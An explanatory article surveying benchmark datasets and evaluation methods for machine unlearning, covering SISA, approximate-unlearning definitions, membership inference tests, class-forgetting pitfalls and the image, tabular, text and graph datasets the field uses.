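# Benchmark datasets for machine unlearning: images, tables, text and graphs

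## What does a dataset need before it can test unlearning?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model that has already been trained. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training algorithm adjusts step by step until the program does well on a collection of examples. Deleting an example from the collection afterwards does not change the weights. Training a new model on the remaining examples is sure to remove the deleted example's influence, but it can take weeks of computing and a lot of money. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Researchers therefore look for ways to alter the existing model at a fraction of the price. *An Introduction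 to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang.

Much of the early motive for machine unlearning came from privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data-protection law, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and laws in California and Canada contain similar provisions. It is less clear how far such a demand applies to a model already trained on the data. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, gives other reasons to remove data. Some records are outdated or wrong and lower a model's accuracy, and some are poisoned, meaning that an attacker planted them in the training set to corrupt the model. Developers of language models also want to remove knowledge such as how to make a biological weapon, whichever training texts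 it came from.

These aims need different tests. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) left poisoning out of *Machine Unlearning* because fixing it only requires recovering the lost accuracy. A person who asks for deletion has a stricter claim, that their data should no longer affect the model at all.

### From a dataset to a benchmark

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. As downloaded, it is set up to test whether a model can classify new photographs. None of its images are marked for deletion, so a researcher has to make several decisions before using it to test unlearning.

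The researcher picks a forget set, the training images whose influence the method should remove. The other training images form the retain set, whose influence should stay. The 10,000 test images are never used for training, so they show both how well the model still works and how it treats images it wasn't trained on. The researcher also chooses an architecture (the design of the network, for instance ResNet-18, a common image classifier) and a training recipe. Researchers usually compare the result with a retrained model, which they train from scratch on the retain set alone.

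Knowing that a method was tested on CIFAR-10 tells a reader rather little, because the test also depends on which images the model is trained on and which are removed. Hayes and colleagues trained their models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and removed 200 random images of one class at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, removed 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images, at random across all classes. Removing random images may also be too easy a test. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that a model memorises most images only weakly, so a random forget set contains few of the images that are hard to remove. They add strongly memorised images to the forget set and examine those.

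A benchmark fixes these choices in advance for everyone who uses it. It consists of one or more datasets together with fixed forget sets, models, metrics and rules for comparison. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition held in 2023 alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. All 1,121 teams were given the same task, in which a model estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces, some of those people ask for deletion, and the team's algorithm has to comply within a time limit. A benchmark can also save its users from having to do the retraining themselves. *ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026), a benchmark for systems that recommend products, music and films, combines nine datasets with nine models and seven unlearning algorithms, and comes with more than a thousand saved models for others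 to work from.

### Exact unlearning, and SISA as its standard example

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. For this reason, Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning in terms of distributions, meaning the models a procedure could produce and how likely each one is. Unlearning is exact when training on all the data and then unlearning gives the same distribution of models as training without the unwanted data from the start. Full retraining meets this definition trivially, and the difficulty is meeting it with less computation.

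Their method, SISA (short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), does so by preparing for deletion requests in advance. The developer splits the training data at random into parts called shards, with each example in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange nothing during training. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice. To classify a new input, the developer combines all the models' predictions by vote. When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the example's shard, goes back to the weights saved before the example's slice was added, and retrains only that shard's model from there.

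With $S$ shards and $R$ slices per shard, the best possible speed-up for one request is $(R+1)S/2$, or 510 for the 20 shards and 50 slices that Bourtoule and colleagues used. Real gains were far smaller because multiple requests usually affect several shards. Handling eight requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and handling 18 on SVHN, photographs of house numbers, was 2.45 times faster, with accuracy falling by less than two percentage points in each case. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and the voting models lost 19.45 points of top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right label was among the top five guesses. Starting from a model already trained on other data cut that loss to about two points.

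SISA's design has two limits. It saves little retraining when deletions are numerous and scattered. If 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images have to be deleted, each of 20 shards loses about 250, and every model needs retraining from nearly the beginning. SISA also guarantees only that the result matches what SISA would have produced without the deleted data, which on a hard task can be a much worse classifier than a single ordinary model.

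### Approximate unlearning

Most methods settle for coming close to the retrained model. The usual definition of "close" has two parameters, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$ (delta). In the form Triantafillou and colleagues give it, an algorithm achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D_f, D) \in R] + \delta$$

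$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D_f, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_r) \in R] + \delta$$

Here $D$ is the full training set, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. $\mathcal{A}$ is the training algorithm, so $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the original model and $\mathcal{A}(D_r)$ the retrained one. $\mathcal{U}$ is the unlearning algorithm, which starts from the original model and has access to the data. $\Pr$ is probability over all the random choices in training and unlearning. $R$ is a set of models, such as all those that label a certain photograph "frog". The number $\varepsilon$, zero or more, limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, allows a small additional difference between them.

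Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0. Then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so if 40 per cent of retrained models label the photograph "frog", between about 36 and 44 per cent of unlearned models must do the same. If both parameters are zero, the probabilities are equal for every $R$ and the unlearning is exact.

The formula is modeled on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the output of a computation. Training with differential privacy does not remove the need for unlearning because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, each record still has a small influence on the model, and a model could not learn if no record influenced it.

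Proofs of such closeness exist mainly for simple models. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives one for linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. For deep networks nobody generally knows $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from theory, so Triantafillou and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ by experiment. They produce many unlearned and many retrained models, feed each of them an image from the forget set, and let an attacker try to tell from the output which sort of model produced it. If $\mathrm{FPR}$ and $\mathrm{FNR}$ are the attacker's rates of false positives and false negatives, the estimate is

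$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

If $\delta$ is negligible, an attacker who guesses at random has false positive and false negative rates of 0.5, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of zero. If both rates are 0.1, $\varepsilon$ is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The evaluation tries many attacks on each image and keeps the most successful, because a weak attack would make any unlearning method look good.

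### Forgetting, utility and cost

An unlearning test has to measure forgetting, utility (how well the model still does its job) and compute together, because a method can easily do well on any two while failing on the third. Resetting a network to random weights erases everything it learned and takes almost no compute, but makes it useless. Leaving the original model unchanged preserves its utility and takes no compute, but forgets nothing. Retraining from scratch without the data to be forgotten achieves both forgetting and utility, but requires the full compute of training.

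Utility and speed are easier to measure. Researchers measure utility by comparing the unlearned model's accuracy on the retain and test sets with the retrained model's. They measure speed by dividing the time retraining takes by the time unlearning takes. The NeurIPS competition capped running time at roughly a fifth of retraining time. It multiplied each model's forgetting score by the ratio of its accuracy to the retrained model's on each of the two sets, so a model with 90% of the retrained model's test accuracy lost 10% of its points.

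Accuracy on the retain set may not reveal a loss of privacy. Hayes and colleagues found that two leading methods increased privacy leakage for more than half of the retained training images.

Researchers disagree mainly about how to test forgetting. *SMI* (2026) states the premise behind most tests, which is that if the data's influence is gone, the model should behave like one retrained without that data. Comparing weights is a poor way to check this, since two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. Most researchers compare outputs instead, and the simplest comparison is accuracy on the forget set.

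### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and then has to remove 5,000 of them, picked at random. The researcher also trains a model from scratch on the other 45,000 and tries two unlearning methods, A and B. The figures below are made up.

| Model | Forget set (5,000 images) | Retain set (45,000) | Test set (10,000) | Time, as a share of retraining |
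|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 99% | 92% | – |
| Retrained | 92% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| Unlearned, method A | 93% | 98% | 91% | 10% |
| Unlearned, method B | 12% | 95% | 85% | 5% |

It is tempting to call B the winner, since it hardly recognises the images it was supposed to forget. But the retrained model, which had none of those 5,000 images in its training data, still classifies 4,600 of them correctly. It learned what frogs and trucks look like from the 45,000 others, and to it the forget set is just more test data. The target is therefore 92 per cent, give or take the small differences between one retraining run and the next. (Had the researcher removed every frog, the retrained model would have scored zero on them.)

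B's accuracy of 12 per cent is close to the 10 per cent expected from blind guessing. If a model does well on ordinary photographs but fails on one particular set of 5,000, an observer can tell which photographs somebody wanted removed. B is also worse than the untouched original when measured by distance from the target, missing it by 80 points rather than 7. Mercuri and colleagues describe a score that divides this gap by the sum of the model's accuracy and the target accuracy, then multiplies by 100. The score is about 0.5 for A, 3.7 for the original and 77 for B.

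A's 93 per cent looks good, but it is limited evidence. Only 350 images separate the original model from the retrained one, so the whole scale from "forgot nothing" to "forgot everything" is seven points long. A could also be right about different images than the retrained model, which a total would hide. Naderloui and colleagues list this among the common faults of unlearning tests. Mercuri and colleagues describe one way to lengthen the scale, which is to alter the forget images before the original training and give them a chosen false label. Only a model trained on the altered images is likely to reproduce that label, so the retrained model scores low on them and any remaining influence is easier to detect.

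### Membership inference, and why its failure proves little

The other common check on forgetting is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced the version that later work builds on. The attacker trains several "shadow" models to imitate the target and, knowing what data they were trained on, labels each of their outputs "in" or "out". The attacker then trains a small classifier to separate the two and applies it to the target's outputs. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) showed that a simple threshold is nearly as accurate as this more elaborate attack.

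To test unlearning, the researcher runs an attack that tries to distinguish images in the forget set from images that were never in training. If the attack cannot tell them apart, its accuracy is near 50 per cent, which many papers have taken as evidence of forgetting.

Hayes and colleagues tested how reliable such a result is. On CIFAR-10 models that had unlearned nothing, a standard attack was right more than 78 per cent of the time. After unlearning with either of two leading methods, SCRUB and a sparsity-based one, its accuracy fell below 55 per cent, nearly to chance. But the standard attack applies the same threshold to every image. A model is confident about a typical truck whether or not it trained on that image, but is confident about an odd-looking one mostly if it did, so no single threshold suits both. The team's own attack sets a separate rule for each image, using 128 shadow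 models that trained on the image and then unlearned it and 128 that never had it. It beat the standard attack in almost every comparison, and models that had seemed private were easy to tell from retrained ones.

Naderloui and colleagues went further by targeting strongly memorised images. They tested their attack against a method based on gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set. The attack identified at least 20 per cent of the targeted images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others, whereas random guessing at the same error rate would have identified only 1 per cent.

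A successful membership inference attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If an attacker can separate forgotten images from images that were never in training, but cannot do so with a model retrained without the forget set, the unlearned model retains some influence from that set. A failed attack could mean either that the influence is gone or that the attack was too weak. Lubitzsch and colleagues dropped membership inference from ERASE for this reason. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) keeps it but concedes that such attacks "cannot certify the absence of residual membership leakage".

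Zhang and colleagues report real results similar to those in the invented table, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a random tenth of the training images to forget. Their retrained model scored 93.25 per cent on the forget set, and a confidence-based attack on it had a success rate of 0.30. The attack had the same success rate against a method called Unroll, but Unroll scored 99.21 per cent on the forget set. They then applied their own test, which splits a group of images in half and measures how strongly the model's outputs on the two halves depend on each other. Training on the images together tends to create this dependence. The test classified 87 per cent of the groups from the forget set as outside the training data for the retrained model, compared with 3 per cent for Unroll.

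They present this as a failure that the existing metrics missed, which is slightly overstated, since an accuracy six points above the target already suggested a problem. Their results are harder to interpret for a method that retrains the model on random labels for the forget set. Its accuracy on that set was 98.63 per cent, nearly as far from the target as Unroll's, yet the new test classified 84 per cent of its groups as outside the training data. At least one of the two measures is misleading about that method, and the experiment does not show which.

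## Which datasets are used most, and for which tasks?

In the April 2026 version of their survey, Wang and colleagues list 24 datasets that recur in unlearning papers, including CIFAR-10. They group the datasets by data type into images, tables, text and graphs, which are networks of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). For each dataset, they give its size, its usual task and some of the unlearning studies that used it.

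The survey by Wang and colleagues lists no benchmark for language models, although it discusses unlearning in them. One likely reason is that they searched the literature in July 2024, when such benchmarks were new. The table below therefore adds three from that year. In TOFU, a model has to forget facts about invented authors; in MUSE, news articles or books; and in WMDP, knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system.

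| Data type | Dataset | Size | Usual task | What a deletion removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 70,000 images | Classification | An image, or every example of a digit |
| Image | CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 60,000 images | Classification | An image or a class |
| Image | CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 60,000 images | Classification | An image or a class |
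| Image | SVHN (house numbers) | 99,289 images | Classification | An image, or every example of a digit |
| Image | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1,281,167 images | Classification | An image or a class |
| Table | Adult (census records) | 48,842 people | Classification: income above $50,000 or not | A person's record |
| Table | Covtype (map data on forest land) | 581,012 patches of land | Classification: type of forest cover | A patch of land |
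| Table | HIGGS (simulated particle collisions) | 11,000,000 collisions | Classification: Higgs boson or not | A collision |
| Table | MovieLens-1M (film ratings) | 1,000,209 ratings | Recommendation | A rating, or all of a user's ratings |
| Table | Yelp2018 (reviews of businesses) | 1,561,406 entries | Recommendation | An entry, or all of a user's entries |
| Text | AG News (news articles) | 127,600 articles | Classification by topic | An article |
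| Text | RCV1 (Reuters news articles) | 804,414 articles | Classification by topic | An article |
| Text, for language models | TOFU (invented authors) | 4,000 questions with answers | Question answering | All facts about some of the authors |
| Text, for language models | MUSE (BBC news, Harry Potter books) | Two collections of text | Text completion and question answering | A set of articles or books |
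| Text, for language models | WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | Question answering | Knowledge of a dangerous subject |
| Graph | Cora (scientific papers) | 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links | Node classification, link prediction | A paper or a link |
| Graph | Citeseer (scientific papers) | 3,327 papers, 4,732 links | Node classification, link prediction | A paper or a link |
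| Graph | PubMed (medical papers) | 19,717 papers, 44,338 links | Node classification, link prediction | A paper or a link |
| Graph | ogbn-arxiv (computer science papers) | 169,343 papers, 1,166,243 links | Node classification, link prediction | A paper or a link |

Node classification here means predicting a paper's subject, and link prediction means predicting which papers cite each other. The sizes come from Wang and colleagues, except in the three language-model rows. Other sources count some of the datasets differently.

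### How well the survey's summary fits its own list

Wang and colleagues write that most unlearning studies train classifiers on images. Their list of datasets cannot confirm this because it does not count studies, but Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022) counted them in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning*. They found at least 29 papers that used MNIST, at least 16 that used a CIFAR dataset and at least 8 that used SVHN. Adult, the most popular non-image dataset, also had at least 8. Images had a large lead in these counts, although one paper can appear in several of them and newer work on language models has probably changed the proportions.

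Four of the seven tabular datasets listed in the survey by Wang and colleagues serve classification, although they write that most serve recommendation. The four are Adult, Covtype, HIGGS and a set of credit card transactions. The other three are Yelp2018 and two sizes of MovieLens, so the recommendation data come from only two separate collections. They cite a single study for all three recommendation datasets and several studies for each classification dataset.

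Ratings can be treated as a table or a graph. Each rating is a row with a user, a film and a score, but it also links a user to a film, and Nguyen and colleagues list MovieLens under graphs. Which description is more useful often depends on the model. LightGCN, a common recommendation model, treats the ratings as a network and passes information along its links.

There is less evidence for the use of text datasets than the list's two rows suggest. Wang and colleagues cite one paper, *DeltaGrad* (2020), for both AG News and RCV1. It presents a method for quickly correcting a model after small changes to its training data. AG News is not among the four datasets the paper names for its evaluation. The paper used RCV1, but in a two-class version with only about 20,000 training articles, compared with the 804,414 articles in the list. Neither dataset tests whether a language model can still reproduce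 a deleted text or answer questions about it.

### Where the pairings came from

Cao and Yang tested four existing systems, one for recommendation and three for classification, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, the 2015 paper that gave the field its name. The recommendation system was LensKit, which recommends films, books and other items. The classifiers were a spam filter for social network posts and two malware detectors, Zozzle for JavaScript code and PJScan for PDF files.

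Cao and Yang's method rewrites a learning algorithm so that the model depends on the training data only through a small number of sums. Zozzle, for example, counts how many malicious and how many harmless scripts contain a given piece of code. To unlearn a script, the program subtracts it from those counts and recalculates the model. LensKit calculates how similar two films are from the ratings of people who rated both. Cao and Yang stored the sums used to calculate each similarity score, so that a rating can be withdrawn by correcting the sums that include it.

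| System | Data | Retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit | 10 million MovieLens ratings | 4 min 56 s | 45 s |
| Zozzle | 142,350 malicious scripts, plus scripts from 10,000 popular websites | 1 day 2 h | 0.987 s |
| Spam filter | Over one million Facebook posts | 30 min | 0.0215 s |
| PJScan | 65 PDF files | 0.157 s | 0.156 s |

The speedup depended heavily on the data. PJScan had none because learning from 65 files takes almost no time, and most of the measured time went to starting and closing the program. LensKit's speedup was below the theoretical maximum because most people rate only a few films, which makes retraining faster than in the worst case.

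In LensKit, a user withdrew a rating to keep it private, and Cao and Yang checked that an attacker could no longer infer it. In the other three systems, the operator removed poisoned examples.

MovieLens is the only dataset from these tests on Wang and colleagues' list. This may be partly because it was public, whereas the malicious scripts came from the company Huawei. Mercuri and colleagues describe a later unlearning study that still used spam data, a million tweets labelled as spam or not. But researchers mostly used the standard datasets of their own fields. *DeltaGrad* used MNIST (1998), Covtype (1999), RCV1 (2004) and HIGGS (2014), which were all created for other purposes before Cao and Yang's paper.

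Later researchers kept using these datasets partly because they were already common. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods on images, explains its selection of datasets and models by what is "commonly used in the machine unlearning community". Reusing the same data makes it easier to compare a new method with older ones. But when datasets are chosen this way, their popularity is weak evidence that they suit the problem.

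### The same datasets in 2026

Recent papers still use these datasets. The examples below are not a full count, so they don't show what share of the field uses them.

*The Unseen Threat* (2026), which looks for traces of forgotten images by slightly altering them, uses only CIFAR-10 in its main experiments. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which tries to identify which class a model has forgotten, uses MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on MNIST, both CIFAR datasets and Adult.

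*CUNO* (Zhang, Braytee and colleagues, 2026) studies the deletion of up to half of a graph's training nodes, using Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. For recommendation, *Obliviate* (Prakash, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses MovieLens-1M and data from Amazon and Yelp.

Some researchers use newer datasets alongside older ones. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) reports its main results on CIFAR-10 and on DermaMNIST, which contains 10,015 close-up photographs of skin, each labelled with one of seven diagnoses. A patient might plausibly ask for such a photograph to be deleted, while a similar request is less likely for CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles.

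### Four reasons for the pairings

Custom keeps datasets paired with the same tasks. Four practical matters explain much of why images were paired with classification, and ratings with recommendation, in the first place: what one request removes, what labels the data carry, which models the field already uses, and whether retraining is practical.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish requests to delete single items, features, classes and whole tasks, and report that requests to delete single items are the most common. What a request removes depends on the dataset. In Adult, each person is one row. In MovieLens-1M, about 6,000 people gave a million ratings, so deleting one person's data removes more than 160 rows on average. Deleting a paper from Cora also removes its links, which can change what the model predicts for the papers around it. Deleting a class removes 5,000 training images from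 CIFAR-10 but 500 from CIFAR-100. In face recognition, a class is usually one person, so deleting a class can fulfil a real person's deletion request.

Researchers need correct answers to measure what a model still knows, so a dataset's labels affect which unlearning tests it supports. CIFAR-10 labels name the object in each photograph but not the photographer, so researchers can use them to test deleting all frogs but not all pictures by one person. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) adds that the CIFAR classes are equal in size and allow tests that remove either a whole class or only some of its images. MovieLens records who rated what, which suits both recommendation and the deletion of a user. The topic labels in AG News can show whether a classifier still sorts articles correctly, but testing what a language model knows requires questions about the articles' content. The labels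 need not concern private information, and Covtype and HIGGS contain no data about people.

Researchers usually use a dataset with the same kinds of models that others have trained on it. Partohaghighi and colleagues pair MNIST with LeNet-5, a small image network, CIFAR with ResNet-18, and Adult with a simple three-layer network. The graph experiments in *CUNO* use GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, three standard designs that combine each node's data with its neighbours'. A method's theory can also limit the choice of model. The guarantees in *DeltaGrad* require a training problem with a single best solution, which deep networks generally lack. Its main comparison therefore uses logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on all four datasets, including the images and the news articles.

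Retraining time can limit which datasets researchers use, because a careful study needs a retrained model for every setting it tests. Partohaghighi and colleagues test four datasets with three ways of choosing the forget set and five random seeds, which requires 60 retrained models. In the recommendation experiments of Prakash and colleagues, retraining took between 56 seconds and 46 minutes. Sixty runs at the longer time would take about two days on one machine. At the 26 hours that Zozzle needed, they would take 65 days. Most researchers can't train a large language model from scratch even once.

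These reasons carry different weight for each data type:

- **Images** come with ready-made classes and small models that are cheap to retrain, which favours classification.
- **Tables** suit the deletion of a person where each row is one person, and recommendation where a person has many rows.
- **Text** for language models makes retraining the main obstacle, so TOFU adds a small set of invented facts to an existing model, and WMDP does without a retrained model.
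- **Graphs** let researchers delete either a node or a link, and the two usual tasks predict a property of the nodes or the presence of links.

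## Why are images tested mainly through classification?

Each training photograph in CIFAR-10 is a separate example with one correct label. Deleting one leaves the other 49,999 unchanged, whereas deleting a paper from a citation network also removes its links. To check what a model retains about a deleted photograph, a researcher only has to see whether the model gives the right label. The share of correct labels over many photographs is the model's accuracy, which is easy to compare with that of other models. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) studies the forgetting of image classes for this reason.

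Small images also make retraining quick enough to repeat many times. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and had each one unlearn 40 different forget sets, producing 10,240 unlearned models. For Google's language model PaLM 2, they used only 20 models that had seen the forget data and 20 that had not. They made each of these by training a copy of an existing model a little further on 1,000 to 1,300 texts.

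### What each dataset adds

MNIST is mostly useful for checking whether a method works at all. A small network correctly classifies about 99 per cent of handwritten digits it wasn't trained on, so a model trained without a random tenth of the training images behaves almost exactly like the original. Removing every image of a 7, however, visibly changes the model's behaviour, and the experiment takes minutes.

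SVHN has the same ten labels, but its digits come from photographs of house fronts, with shadows, odd typefaces and bits of neighbouring digits. CIFAR-10 contains images of animals and vehicles, which vary more within a class than digits do.

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so it has only 500 training images per class. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) trained a network that fitted practically all of its training images but classified only 75 per cent of the test images correctly. If such a network completely forgets a random set of training images, its accuracy on them should fall by about 25 percentage points, compared with about five for a good CIFAR-10 classifier. The classes are also grouped into families, so a researcher can remove maples and test whether the model gets worse at recognising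 oaks.

How well a network does on new images also affects how easily a test can detect training. Zhang and colleagues retrained models without a random tenth of the data, then used their split-half test to sort groups of 400 images into those the model had trained on and those it had not. On a scale where 1 is perfect sorting, the test scored 0.63 on SVHN, 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on CIFAR-100, with the same type of network each time. A test could therefore easily miss a trace of training on SVHN that would be obvious on CIFAR-100.

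ImageNet is larger, so retraining on it repeatedly takes a lot of compute. *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test forgetting classes, but the paper's main experiments test forgetting individual images from CIFAR-10. Many studies use nothing larger than Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

### Forgetting a whole class

Researchers usually remove either a whole class or a random sample of images from all classes, and the accuracy a model should have on the removed images is very different in each case. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a model retrained without one class scored 0 per cent on it, because it had never seen the label. When Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, their retrained model still classified about 95 per cent of the removed images correctly.

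A score of zero on a class is easy to fake. An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, which I will write as $h$. The last layer then gives each class $k$ a score,

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

and the model answers with the highest-scoring class. The weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ belong to that class alone. If somebody changes $b_k$ for "frog" to minus one million, the model will never answer "frog" again. Its accuracy on frogs drops to zero and its accuracy on everything else stays the same or rises slightly, although only one of its roughly 11 million numbers has changed.

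Gao and colleagues tested a less crude version of this by running existing unlearning methods on the last layer only. To test what the features still contained, they then trained a new last layer, called a linear probe, on images of all ten classes, including the forgotten one. The table gives their accuracies on test images after forgetting one CIFAR-10 class.

| Model | Other nine classes | Forgotten class | Forgotten class, with a probe |
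|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | 94.7% | 0.0% | 77.4% |
| Random labels, whole network | 92.9% | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| Random labels, last layer only | 93.4% | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| SalUn | 93.2% | 0.0% | 92.6% |
| SCRUB | 91.4% | 0.0% | 74.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 92.9% | 0.0% | 67.1% |

The random-label method trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for that set. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere. NegGrad+ increases the error on the forget set while training normally on the rest. (The probe figure for the last-layer version equals the original's because the features are identical.)

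Changing only the last layer scored slightly better on the two usual accuracies than changing the whole network. Gao and colleagues explain this using neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class gather around a mean $\mu_k$, and the class's weights $w_k$ point in the same direction as that mean. They prove that if the means stay fixed, gradient ascent on a class turns its weights into $-(1-\gamma)\mu_k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The weights then point directly away from the class's features, but those features still form a tight cluster. Measurements on real networks also found that weights and means were misaligned for the forgotten class and still aligned for the others.

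### How much of the class is still there?

A probe can recognise the forgotten class 77 per cent of the time even from the features of a retrained network that never saw it, because what the network learned about other vehicles, for example, also helps with aeroplanes. So only the 15 points by which the random-label model's 92.5 per cent exceeds this score are evidence of incomplete forgetting. SCRUB and NegGrad+ scored below the retrained model.

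On CIFAR-100 the comparison depends on how many classes the researchers removed. When they removed one class, the probe scored 85 per cent on the retrained model, higher than on any unlearned model. When they removed ten, it scored 61 per cent on the retrained model and higher on all seven unlearned models. The single-class figures rest on only 100 test images and are probably noisy, but they don't support the idea that unlearning always leaves more behind than retraining.

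Gao and colleagues also propose a remedy, which ties each class's last-layer weights to the mean of its features so that a method cannot simply move the weights away from those features. They count it as a success when a probe recovers less from the unlearned model than from the retrained one. If the goal is to match the retrained model, though, a lower probe score is also an error. Their modified SCRUB reduced the probe's score to 61 per cent, but the model itself still classified 34 per cent of the forgotten class correctly, when the target was zero.

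Two later studies treated the retrained model more carefully. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained ten CIFAR-10 models without one class to see how much such models vary. They compared the models' features with a similarity score that is 1 when two networks arrange the same images in the same way. On the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.84. All seven unlearning methods scored lower, including SCRUB at 0.52 and a method called SSD at 0.60, although six of the seven had brought accuracy on that class to about zero.

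An unlearned model's features may differ from a retrained model's without containing recoverable knowledge, so Yong and colleagues also trained the models further on five images of the forgotten class. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90 per cent accuracy on the class, after 44 to 48 passes through the data. SSD models needed only 25 to 35 passes and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes, which suggests that they had retained some knowledge of the forgotten class. Models unlearned with a method called Amnesiac never reached 90 per cent, although their similarity score of only 0.09 had made them look much worse than the SSD models when judged by features alone.

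A probe or relearning test that uses real images of the forgotten class might teach the model that class again. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) avoids this by training without images. It generates random feature vectors and passes them through the unlearned model's last layer. Vectors that the layer confidently assigns to a class keep that label, while the least confident ones, which tend to lie near the borders between classes, get the forgotten class's label. The method then retrains only the last layer on these vectors and tests it on real images. The forgotten class returned with several leading unlearning methods, and with some it returned more fully than in a model retrained without that class. That excess is better evidence than a high probe score that the model retained something about the class, though it doesn't show that the model remembers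 any particular photograph.

Examining the wrong answers is another check, and it takes less computation. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) shows that a model retrained without images of automobiles mostly assigns them to similar classes. A model that spreads them evenly over birds, frogs and ships also has zero accuracy on automobiles, but it does not behave like the retrained model.

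### Forgetting random images

When the images to be forgotten are chosen at random, by contrast, a model that has hardly changed can look as if it has unlearned them. Fan and colleagues tested CF-k, a method that continues training only the last layers, on the retain set. After CF-k was used to unlearn a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the model still classified 99.98 per cent of those images correctly, compared with 94.7 per cent for the retrained model, so it had forgotten almost nothing.

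Fan and colleagues averaged the distance from the retrained model over four measures: accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and the result of a membership inference attack. CF-k's average was 4.4 points, because it nearly matched the retrained model on the retain and test sets, which offset its failure on the other two measures. It was level with the random-label method and ahead of SCRUB, which averaged 9.9 points and varied greatly from run to run. Hayes and colleagues examined CF-k image by image and found that it did little to reduce the risk of detection for most of the images it was supposed to forget.

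### What makes a forget set hard?

Some images leave a much bigger mark on a model than others. Zhao and colleagues measured this with a memorisation score from earlier work. For image $i$ with picture $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $f$ is a trained model, $\mathcal{A}$ the training algorithm and $D$ the training set. If every model trained with a strange-looking frog labels it correctly, but only a fifth of those trained without it do, the score is 0.8. An ordinary frog scores close to zero.

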